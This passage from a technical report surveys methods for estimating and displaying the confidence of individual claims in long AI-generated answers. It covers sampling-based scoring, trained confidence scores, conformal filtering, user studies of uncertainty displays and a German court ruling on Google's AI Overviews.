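With the first formula and a threshold of 0.6, the system deletes the third and fifth claims, leaving "The Bob Marley Museum is in the singer's former home in Kingston, the city where he was born."

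The system has removed the wrong opening year, but it has also removed the correct year of Marley's death, because half the versions didn't mention it. It has kept a false birthplace because the model usually makes the same mistake; Marley was born in the village of Nine Mile. Hedging would have saved some information. If the five contradicting versions all gave 1986, the system could have written that the museum opened "in 1986 or 1987", which is true.

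The second formula would have kept the year of death. In tests, however, it did much worse than the first. These are the claim-level results in *Atomic Calibration* for Llama 3 8B, on biographies and on WildHallucinations, a set of topics that people had asked chatbots about:

| Method | Biographies: ECE / AUROC | WildHallucinations: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all versions | 0.100 / 0.831 | 0.111 / 0.820 |
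| Share of versions that mention the claim | 0.374 / 0.642 | 0.219 / 0.654 |
| Model rates the claim from 0 to 10 | 0.268 / 0.711 | 0.053 / 0.798 |
| Share of all versions, combined with the rating | 0.041 / 0.852 | 0.043 / 0.883 |

The likely reason is that models invent different details each time. If a made-up award appears in only one version of a biography and no other version contradicts it, the second formula gives it a perfect score. The first formula lowers a claim's score for each version that omits it. This catches more inventions but also penalises true details that a model mentions only sometimes.

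Combining the counts with the model's own rating worked best, probably because the two make different mistakes. The combination in the last row weights each score by how far the two disagree. An ordinary weighted average achieved most of the gain in AUROC, but on biographies its ECE was 0.109, no better than the counts alone. Ratings improved with model size. On biographies, their ECE fell from 0.268 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.106 with the 70-billion-parameter version, while the ECE of the counts stayed at 0.100. The advantage of sampling over self-rating may therefore be smaller in the much larger models that companies use today. Müller and colleagues found that agreement easily beat stated confidence, but they left out methods that score single claims, so their comparison doesn't settle this.

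Bouchard and colleagues compared several more elaborate ways of using the samples. One method turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year did Bob Marley die?", and asks the model that question repeatedly. This avoids the problem of versions that don't mention the claim, but requires another round of sampling for every claim. Another method builds a network that links claims to the versions that support them. Checking each claim directly against the full text of the other versions worked as well as these methods or better. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

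LUQ's original results are for whole answers. Its uncertainty score had a correlation of −0.85 with the factual precision of Gemini 1.0 Pro's biographies, so biographies with more disagreement tended to have more errors. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4, at −0.60. GPT-4 declined about 13% of the questions, mostly about obscure people, which probably removed many of the cases that are easiest to identify as unreliable.

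### Confidence written into the answer

A model could instead mark doubtful claims as it writes, without generating extra versions. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this when asked. Each of about 4,000 questions asks for a paragraph that covers specific facts, such as a film's director, running time and awards. The benchmark also has a short question for each fact, so researchers can compare how a model treats the same fact in long and short answers.

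The researchers asked each model every short question five times and counted a fact as unknown if all five answers were wrong. They then asked for the paragraph and told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. None of the ten models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expressed uncertainty about more than 6% of the unknown facts. Eight of the ten hedged slightly more often in short answers, but no model hedged on more than 5.4% of unknown facts there.

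This test is a little harsh because it counts a fact as unknown even when a model gives the same wrong answer five times and so may have no sign of doubt to express. But this is unlikely to account for nearly all of the missing hedges.

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve two small models. For long answers from Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| Method | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts stated correctly | Facts handled correctly overall |
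|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to express uncertainty | 1.1% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
| Instruction with ten examples | 12.5% | 75.8% | 51.5% |
| Training on long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.1% |
| Training on long and short answers | 34.2% | 65.7% | 53.6% |

The last column counts a known fact as handled correctly if the model states it correctly, and an unknown fact if the model hedges. Training made the model hedge far more, but it lost almost as much on known facts as it gained on unknown ones. About 40% of the hedges from the model trained on long answers were on facts counted as known. Some of these hedges may have been reasonable, since one right answer in five was enough for a fact to count as known. Training on short answers alone helped little with long ones, where it raised the share of unknown facts hedged to only 13.4%.

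A hedge is either present or absent, whereas a number can express degrees of doubt. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, a team with the same lead researcher as LUQ trained models to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A separate fact-check, also on a scale from 0 to 10, supplies the correct score. After dividing both by 10, the reward for a sentence is, apart from a scaling factor,

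$$r = 1 + \frac{f \ln c + (1-f)\ln(1-c)}{R}$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence, $f$ is the result of the fact-check and $R$ is a constant, about 6.9 in the published code. The code treats a score of 10 as very slightly less than full confidence, so that the logarithm stays finite. For sentences that are entirely true or entirely false, the reward works out as follows:

| Score the model writes | Reward if true | Reward if false |
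|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Giving a sentence a score of 10 instead of 9 raises the reward by less than 0.02 if the sentence is true and lowers it by 1.67 if it is false. A 10 therefore raises the expected reward only if the sentence has at least about a 99% chance of being true. The code then stretches the rewards and adds a small bonus for accuracy, which changes these figures somewhat. Apart from its effect on that bonus, a false sentence doesn't reduce the reward as long as the model gives it a low score.

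The researchers also tried direct preference optimization, in which the model learns to prefer a text with the fact-checked scores over the same text with random ones. On a fixed set of biographies, the two versions of LoVeC compared with LUQ as follows:

| Method | Calibration error | Rank correlation with the fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| LoVeC, trained with the reward | 0.042 | 0.647 |
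| LoVeC, trained on preferences | 0.073 | 0.656 |

LoVeC was much better calibrated but ranked the sentences only slightly better. Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, so LoVeC's main advantage is that it ranks about as well without sampling. Averaging its scores with LUQ's raised the rank correlation by a mean of about five points, so sampling still added information.

LoVeC gives one score to each sentence. If a sentence contains both a museum's address and its opening year, a score of 5 doesn't show which of the two is doubtful.

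### Reasoning about each claim before writing

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, April 2026) introduced CURE, a method that has the model reason about what it might include in an answer, and how sure it is, before writing it. In one example, the model notes that it can't verify a date and gives the claim a confidence of 0.3. It then lists its claims with a confidence figure for each, drops those below a threshold and writes the answer from the rest.

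The training has three stages. In the first, the model learns the format and gets rewards for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning. The second trains only its confidence. Another model corrects the confidence figures in an output, along with the reasoning behind them, and the model being trained learns to prefer the corrected version. Both versions make the same claims, so the preference can only be about confidence.

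In the last stage, each true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and each false one subtracts 0.6, so the model should include a claim only if its chance of being true is above 60%. This reward rescales the penalty for wrong answers proposed by Kalai and colleagues and applies it to single claims. The researchers prevent this reward from changing how the model writes its confidence figures.

They trained confidence and accuracy in separate stages because training them together worked poorly. As more of the model's claims became true, it could do well by being confident about everything, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9.

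Liu and Wang report that CURE improved claim accuracy by up to 39.9% and AUROC by 16.0%. Both are relative gains over other methods. The first comparison is with L2RF, which rewards a model for accurate, detailed and relevant answers. The second is with LitCab, which adjusts the model's token probabilities. All the methods used Llama 3.1 8B:

| Benchmark | Claim accuracy: L2RF / CURE | AUROC: LitCab / CURE |
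|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% / 84.4% | 0.575 / 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% / 90.2% | 0.601 / 0.669 |
| Biographies | 47.1% / 65.9% | 0.693 / 0.676 |

The 39.9% gain is a relative increase on biographies, from 47.1% to 65.9%, or 18.8 percentage points. The 16.0% gain is also relative, from an AUROC of 0.575 to 0.667 on FactBench. An AUROC of 0.667 is still modest, since a false claim would get a higher confidence score than a true one about a third of the time.

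CURE made biographies more accurate, but its confidence scores were no better at separating true claims from false ones. Its AUROC was slightly lower than the original model's 0.691, and its ECE was higher (0.189 compared with 0.124). Liu and Wang explain that the original model was often wrong and gave uniformly low confidence, which makes calibration look good. That could explain the ECE but not the AUROC, because uniform scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Perhaps training had already removed the false claims that were easiest to recognise, and the remaining ones were harder to tell from true claims.

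In *Atomic Calibration*, simple counting reached an AUROC of 0.831 on biographies with a similar model. The claims and fact-checks differ too much for a direct comparison, but this gives some reason to doubt that CURE's confidence figures are better than sampling at finding errors. CURE's advantage is that the model makes fewer false claims. It also covered about as many of the expected facts as the original model on a benchmark that measures this, so it didn't become more accurate simply by leaving most things out.

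### Deleting claims to meet an error target

All of these methods need a threshold below which claims are deleted, but a threshold of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the remaining claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to bound the error rate on new ones. This method works with any claim score, but a poor score makes the system delete more true claims.

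The method starts with a calibration set of $n$ answers in which people have checked every claim. For each answer, it finds the lowest safe threshold, at or above which all the remaining claims are true. In the Marley example, the false claims have scores of 0.40 and 0.70, so the threshold must be just above 0.70, and only the first two claims survive. The method then sorts the $n$ thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

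$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will accept. With 99 calibration answers and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its own safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them. It has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th threshold, so

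$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This probability is an average over questions. Suppose 80% of questions are about famous people, and 97.5% of those answers have no errors after filtering. The other 20% are about obscure people, and only 60% of those answers have no errors. The average is the guaranteed 90%, but someone who asks about an obscure person gets a much less reliable answer. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set could produce a threshold too low for most later questions.

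Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using five extra samples per answer to score the claims. About a quarter of the original biographies had no false claims, and deleting about half of all claims raised that share to 80%. For answers to real Google queries, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share without false claims by roughly 15 percentage points.

The remaining text can be vague. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter deleted his date and place of birth and a claim about three award nominations. It kept the statements that he worked for The Globe and Mail, wrote books on Canadian politics and history, and taught journalism.

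An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how much this matters. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one page, using retrieved text:

| Target | Claims kept | Answers with any text left | Of those, answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
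| 80% | 67% | 81% | 77% |
| 90% | 41% | 61% | 85% |
| 95% | 11% | 21% | 89% |

At the 95% target, the filter removed every claim from 79% of the answers. Only 89% of the remaining answers were fully supported, but counting the empty ones as fully supported brings the total to about 98%. Of the claims the filter kept, 90% were supported at the lowest target and 87% at the highest, so it met the stricter target mainly by producing empty answers.

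Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found that high targets produced answers with little useful content. The guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the calibration questions or when the researchers added distracting material. A search engine would face both problems. Its trending queries change daily, so a threshold based on last month's questions may not suit questions about a new event.

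The labels must also be correct. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in crowd workers' earlier checks that they checked every claim in 50 answers from each dataset themselves. A search engine's operator would have to repeat this work as users' queries changed.

### Claims that lose their context

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change what they mean. When GPT-4 wrote about John Estes for Mohri and Hashimoto, it listed four people with that name, including a blues guitarist born in 1899 and a member of the Texas House of Representatives. "John Estes was born in 1899" and "John Estes served in the Texas House" might both pass a check, since each could be true of someone. A system that merged them could then wrongly attribute both facts to one man. In this case, the filter avoided the problem by keeping only the guitarist.

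Claims can also depend on one another. Suppose a summary says that Marley died in 1981 and that the museum opened five years later. If a filter deletes the year of his death, the reader can no longer tell when the museum opened. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto judge each claim separately and treat this as sufficient for the whole output. In a chain of reasoning, the filter might keep a true step but delete the step that justifies it.

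Consistent errors are a more serious problem because better splitting would not remove them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the LUQ paper that the score can be wrong when a model has learned more false than true information about a subject. In that case, even if seven out of ten versions of an answer support the claim that Marley was born in Kingston, their agreement is no evidence that the claim is true.

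### The cost of repeated sampling

For a summary of 283 words, the average in the health audit, ten extra versions add about 2,800 words that users won't see. If the summary makes 13 claims, comparing each claim with each version takes 130 comparisons. Google's search volume and the rate of Overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample of trending queries would imply about 78 million Overviews an hour. At 13 claims each, these would require about 10 billion comparisons an hour.

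This is a rough upper estimate. Google could store the results for popular queries, or sample only when a method that needs less computation suggests a problem. It could also generate the versions at the same time to limit the delay, although this wouldn't reduce the computation.

LoVeC avoids most of the extra computation because the model writes each score as part of its answer. On 792 test questions, it was about 20 times faster than LUQ. CURE doesn't need multiple versions of the answer either, but the model has to write out its reasoning and a list of claims before the answer.

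Using token probabilities takes even less compute, since the model has already calculated them. Liu and Wang matched each claim to the words that expressed it and combined those words' token probabilities. For the original Llama model, this gave an AUROC of 0.691 on biographies but only 0.541 on FactBench, which is close to chance.

A search engine can also check each claim against the pages it has retrieved. Chen and colleagues used small classifiers to check whether a reference text supported each claim. The classifiers did as well as or better than prompting a language model for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, the reference texts contained enough information to answer the questions, which retrieved pages often do not. Such a check also measures whether the pages support a claim, not whether it is true, so it would approve Thomas Germain's claim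 to a hot-dog championship if his blog post was among the pages.

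## Showing uncertainty to readers

A search engine with a good confidence score for every claim would still have to decide how to show those scores. Readers might overlook a mark of uncertainty, misread it, or distrust the whole page because of it.

An uncertainty display works if it helps readers accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so lower trust alone doesn't show that it works. Suppose 91 of 100 summaries are right and readers normally accept all of them. One warning makes readers reject ten summaries at random, about nine of them right and one wrong. A more accurate warning also makes them reject ten, but seven of those are wrong. Trust falls equally in both cases, but readers judge about 83 summaries correctly with the random warning, 95 with the accurate one, and 91 with no warning.

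Three of the four experiments below measured whether people ended up with right answers. The largest instead measured trust, willingness to share, clicks and time spent on each page.

### Colouring doubtful numbers

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of SUVs. The correct answer was always the car with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, with 90 US participants, some used an ordinary search engine and others a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without links. The last of the five choices included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner because the model tended to give that car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down.

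| | Ordinary search | Model-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right on the four easy choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right on the last choice | 93% | 47% |

People using the model finished in half the time, and they were just as accurate until it made a mistake. On the last choice, all 27 people who received wrong answers picked the wrong car without questioning the figures, while the 24 who received right answers picked the right one. Many of those misled had pasted the whole question into the search box. People who reworded it or asked several smaller questions did better. The two groups rated their search results about equally reliable.

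In the second experiment, 120 people used a model-based tool to make three choices. The tool used GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for the newer GPT-3.5. One group saw plain text. Another saw a measurement in red if the model had given its main token a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red marks, with the other measurements in green. Accuracy was high in all groups on the two easy choices, but on the other choice it was 26% with plain text, 53% with red marks and 58% with red and green.

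The highlighting worked by making people ask follow-up questions. In the two groups that saw it, 24 people began the second choice with a query comparing both cars, and five of them asked a useful follow-up question. On the last choice, 31 people began that way, and 15 of them asked one. With plain text, 19 people began both choices with a query comparing the cars. All 19 got the second choice right and the last one wrong, and only two asked a useful follow-up question on either.

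The token probabilities were real, but the researchers arranged the test to make them informative. They put the correct measurements in the model's prompt for every query except the first query for the last choice. As a result, the low-confidence figures were mostly errors, and a second query usually returned the right figure. In an ordinary search engine, some correct numbers would be marked red, and the model might repeat its mistake when asked again. Even in the test's favourable conditions, more than four in ten people who saw the highlighting picked the wrong car.

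### Hedging at random

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging phrases on 404 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that were presented as a fictional search engine's but came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. Everyone could also search the web.

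| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Answers with no hedges | 63.9% |
| Half the answers hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but...") | 67.9% |
| Half the answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% |

The improvement with impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. First-person hedges helped, but they also made people less willing to use the system, which gives a company a reason not to add them.

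The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was wrong. An exploratory analysis shows how it could still help. These are the percentages of people who answered correctly:

| Type of hedge | AI right: unhedged / hedged | AI wrong: unhedged / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2 / 89.2 | 43.6 / 52.0 |
| Impersonal | 94.8 / 83.1 | 32.8 / 48.0 |

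A hedge made people more likely to reject an answer whether it was right or wrong. With half the answers wrong, the benefit outweighed the cost. At the 9% error rate that Oumi measured for AI Overviews, it probably would not. If people responded in the same way, a random first-person hedge would change their accuracy by

$$0.09 \times 8.4 - 0.91 \times 3.0 \approx -2.0$$

percentage points. An impersonal hedge would cost about nine points. These are rough estimates, but they show why a search engine that is usually right needs hedges that fall mainly on its errors.

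### Marking words, steps or whole answers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty in a similar medical test with 192 people, split into four groups of 48. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and half of them were wrong. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. A third saw uncertain words shaded red, and the fourth saw no scores.

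In the table, people "accepted" an answer if their own final answer matched it:

| Display | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 48.3% | 65.7% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 42.7% | 64.8% |
| Scored steps | 82.0% | 48.1% | 64.6% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 44.9% | 61.7% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers.

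The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 on a five-point scale to 4.09 with a single score and 3.96 with scored steps. People's confidence in the AI's answers did not change significantly in the main analysis, though the paper's exploratory analysis gives different averages.

The diagram of reasoning steps also reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores. They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% without scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of looking elsewhere. A display meant to encourage caution could make readers less likely to find an error.

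The researchers used the model's real scores and deliberately left them uncalibrated, as they would be in many current systems. One participant complained that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers". The shading was based on token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used stated confidence. The experiment can't show whether shaded words would work better with a more accurate score.

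### Trust in highlighted summaries

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest experiment, with 4,927 US adults. Each participant read responses to nine searches on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated every response on a seven-point trust scale. The text came from Google's AI Overviews in January 2024, when Google still called them the Search Generative Experience. Different groups saw the same text with different additions. Compared with the plain AI response, the average changes were:

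| Addition | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The effects of links and highlighting were statistically significant but small. Making some of the links broken or irrelevant did not significantly change trust or willingness to share. References therefore raised trust even when they could not support the text. Ding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about random citations, but with weaker evidence.

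The paper reports that highlighting lowered trust whether it marked high or low confidence. The data do not clearly support this, because no group saw high-confidence marks alone. People in the highlighting group saw only orange marks, for low confidence, on some pages, and both orange and green marks, for low and high confidence, on others. Trust was 0.34 points lower on pages with only orange marks than on pages with both colours. Highlighting lowered trust by about 0.16 points on average, so if about half the pages had only orange marks, trust fell by roughly 0.33 points on those pages and hardly changed on the others. The orange marks probably caused nearly all of the decline, and the green ones may have offset it.

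Li and Aral placed these marks by hand, so they did not reflect a model's confidence either. They marked statements with valid references in green and claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online in orange. They told participants that the colours showed whether Google Search had found similar or differing content. Lower trust might have been a sensible response to that information, but nobody tested whether participants could tell accurate statements from inaccurate ones, so we can't know whether their judgement improved.

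People in the highlighting group also spent about five seconds less on each page than those who saw the plain response. The researchers had removed the references from the highlighted version, so participants couldn't open a cited source when a highlight made them doubt a claim. In the car experiment, by contrast, people could search again when they saw a red number.

### Why the experiments disagree

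The four experiments used very different signals:

| Experiment | Source of the signal | Did it identify errors? | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Token probabilities, with prompts arranged by the researchers | Mostly, by design | More right choices when the model erred |
| Kim and colleagues | Random placement | No | More right answers, with half the AI's answers wrong |
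| Villavicencio and colleagues | The model's own uncalibrated scores | Not reliably | No significant change in accuracy |
| Li and Aral | Marks placed by hand on conflicting evidence | Not tested | Not measured |

The findings conflict most on small marks inside the text. These marks doubled accuracy on the hard car choice but only raised agreement with the AI on the medical questions. One likely reason is that the signals differed in quality. Another is that the car tool marked only the measurements people needed, while the medical display could shade any word, even when the model was unsure only of the wording. Some participants called the shading "visual noise".

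Checking was also much easier in the car experiment, where a second query usually returned the correct number. The medical questions were difficult even for people who searched. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. A warning can prompt someone to check without giving them a reliable way to find the answer.

The results for trust and confidence conflict less than they seem. Li and Aral asked how much people trusted a response, while Villavicencio and colleagues found a drop in people's confidence in themselves. In the car experiment, highlighting improved choices without significantly changing how reliable people thought the tool was. A display can therefore improve people's judgement without increasing their trust, and a company that tested it only by asking users whether they trusted it could reject a display that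 worked.

The car result also fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that readers were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. In both cases, people benefited from a signal related to accuracy.

### Displays for short and long answers

One label, such as "probably 1987", is enough for an answer with a single claim. A longer summary needs marks on separate claims, but the more claims it makes, the more marks readers will see. Suppose 5% of claims are false, and a system marks 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It then marks

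$$0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.125$$

or one claim in eight. Only about a quarter of the marks are on false claims. A one-claim answer has a mark 12.5% of the time, but if claims are independent, a 13-claim summary has at least one mark about 82% of the time. Readers who see marks on most summaries, usually on true claims, may learn to ignore them.

The system could mark fewer claims by setting a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more errors. With a better score, it could mark fewer claims and still miss fewer errors. None of the four experiments tested accurate marks on a summary with many claims, so we don't know how many marks readers can see before they start ignoring them. Marking only the claims that answer the question, as the car tool did with its measurements, might reduce the problem.

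Another option is to shorten the answer. The results of Zhao and colleagues and of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this would remove some of the less accurate claims and prevent some unwarranted confidence, but it would also remove true details that some readers want. The four experiments did not test this option, since they did not compare answers of different lengths.

The search engine could also show no summary. The group without AI answers in Kim's experiment did better than any group with them, but only because the AI was wrong half the time. When the AI was right, seeing its unhedged answer raised people's accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 33.0%. If $a$ is the chance that the AI is right, its answer helps on average when

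$$10.6a > 31.7(1-a)$$

which is true when $a$ is above about 75%. By this estimate, an AI that was right 91% of the time would raise people's accuracy by about seven points, so removing every summary would do harm. Removing those with less than a 75% chance of being right would help, if the search engine could identify them.

The threshold depends on how well people do without the AI. In the car experiment, ordinary search worked so well that the same calculation gives a threshold of about 94%. That figure is very uncertain, because the model's small advantage on the easy choices could be due to chance. People finished in half the time with the model, which might justify a few more errors in choosing what to read but not in choosing a drug dose. On the medical questions, people took longer with the AI (2.13 minutes per question) than without it (1.57 minutes).

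### What search products show

Google's AI Overviews carry the same warning whether they are right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues describe such warnings as ubiquitous on the major chatbot platforms. According to a German judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's summary appears under the label "Übersicht mit KI" ("AI Overview"), link symbols beside parts of the text open a box of related search results, and a three-dot menu opens further information about the source.

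Readers can follow the links to check a claim, but the links don't indicate how likely it is to be true. An assistant can also decline to answer, though the assistants in the EBU's 2025 study did so for only 0.5% of questions. Google may also not show an Overview because the system lacked confidence, but readers can't tell whether that was the reason or whether it had nothing useful to add.

Bayes' rule shows why a fixed disclaimer can't separate good answers from bad ones. The chance that an answer is wrong, given that a warning appears, is

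$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{warning})}$$

A permanent disclaimer appears on every answer, right or wrong, so it leaves a 9% chance of error at 9%. If a warning instead appeared on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the chance of error would be about 37% for answers with the warning and 4% for those without. Readers would then have a reason to check the answers with warnings first.

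A permanent disclaimer could still make people more careful in general. In the closest test, Li and Aral's experiment, an explanation described the strengths of AI search and warned of misrepresented facts and bias. The explanation had no significant effect on average trust, but it was more favourable than a plain disclaimer, so its reassurance may have cancelled out its warnings.

Li and Aral note that Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, introduced coloured highlighting for statements that online evidence supported or contradicted. This highlighting is more specific than a disclaimer because it varies with the claim.

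### A German ruling on false Overviews

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) had to decide whether Google was responsible for false statements in its Overviews. Two related Munich publishers had sued over summaries that appeared in January 2026 when someone searched for a company name with the German word for "scam". The Overviews linked the publishers to subscription traps and other dubious practices. The publishers said the system had mixed them up with unrelated companies.

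Google argued that it was just displaying other people's information and should be liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The court disagreed and granted most of the injunction the publishers asked for. According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), the judges reasoned that an Overview evaluates and summarises results in new words, so its statements are Google's own. German law gives search engines more protection when they only list other people's pages.

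The judgment is dated 28 May, but news of it spread in June, and Connor dates it to 12 June. Vetrugno notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that it is an interim injunction. Google said it would appeal. It also told The Decoder that Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

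Google had argued in court that users could check the links and already knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly, which is the reasoning behind a general disclaimer. According to Connor, the judges rejected this argument because the Overview was a complete statement that readers could understand without the links, and nothing in it indicated that its content was unreliable. This finding concerns one Overview, so it does not establish that a warning beside the false claims would have protected Google.

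By the time of the judgment, Google's Overviews for the search had changed. According to LG München I, the new text told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context.
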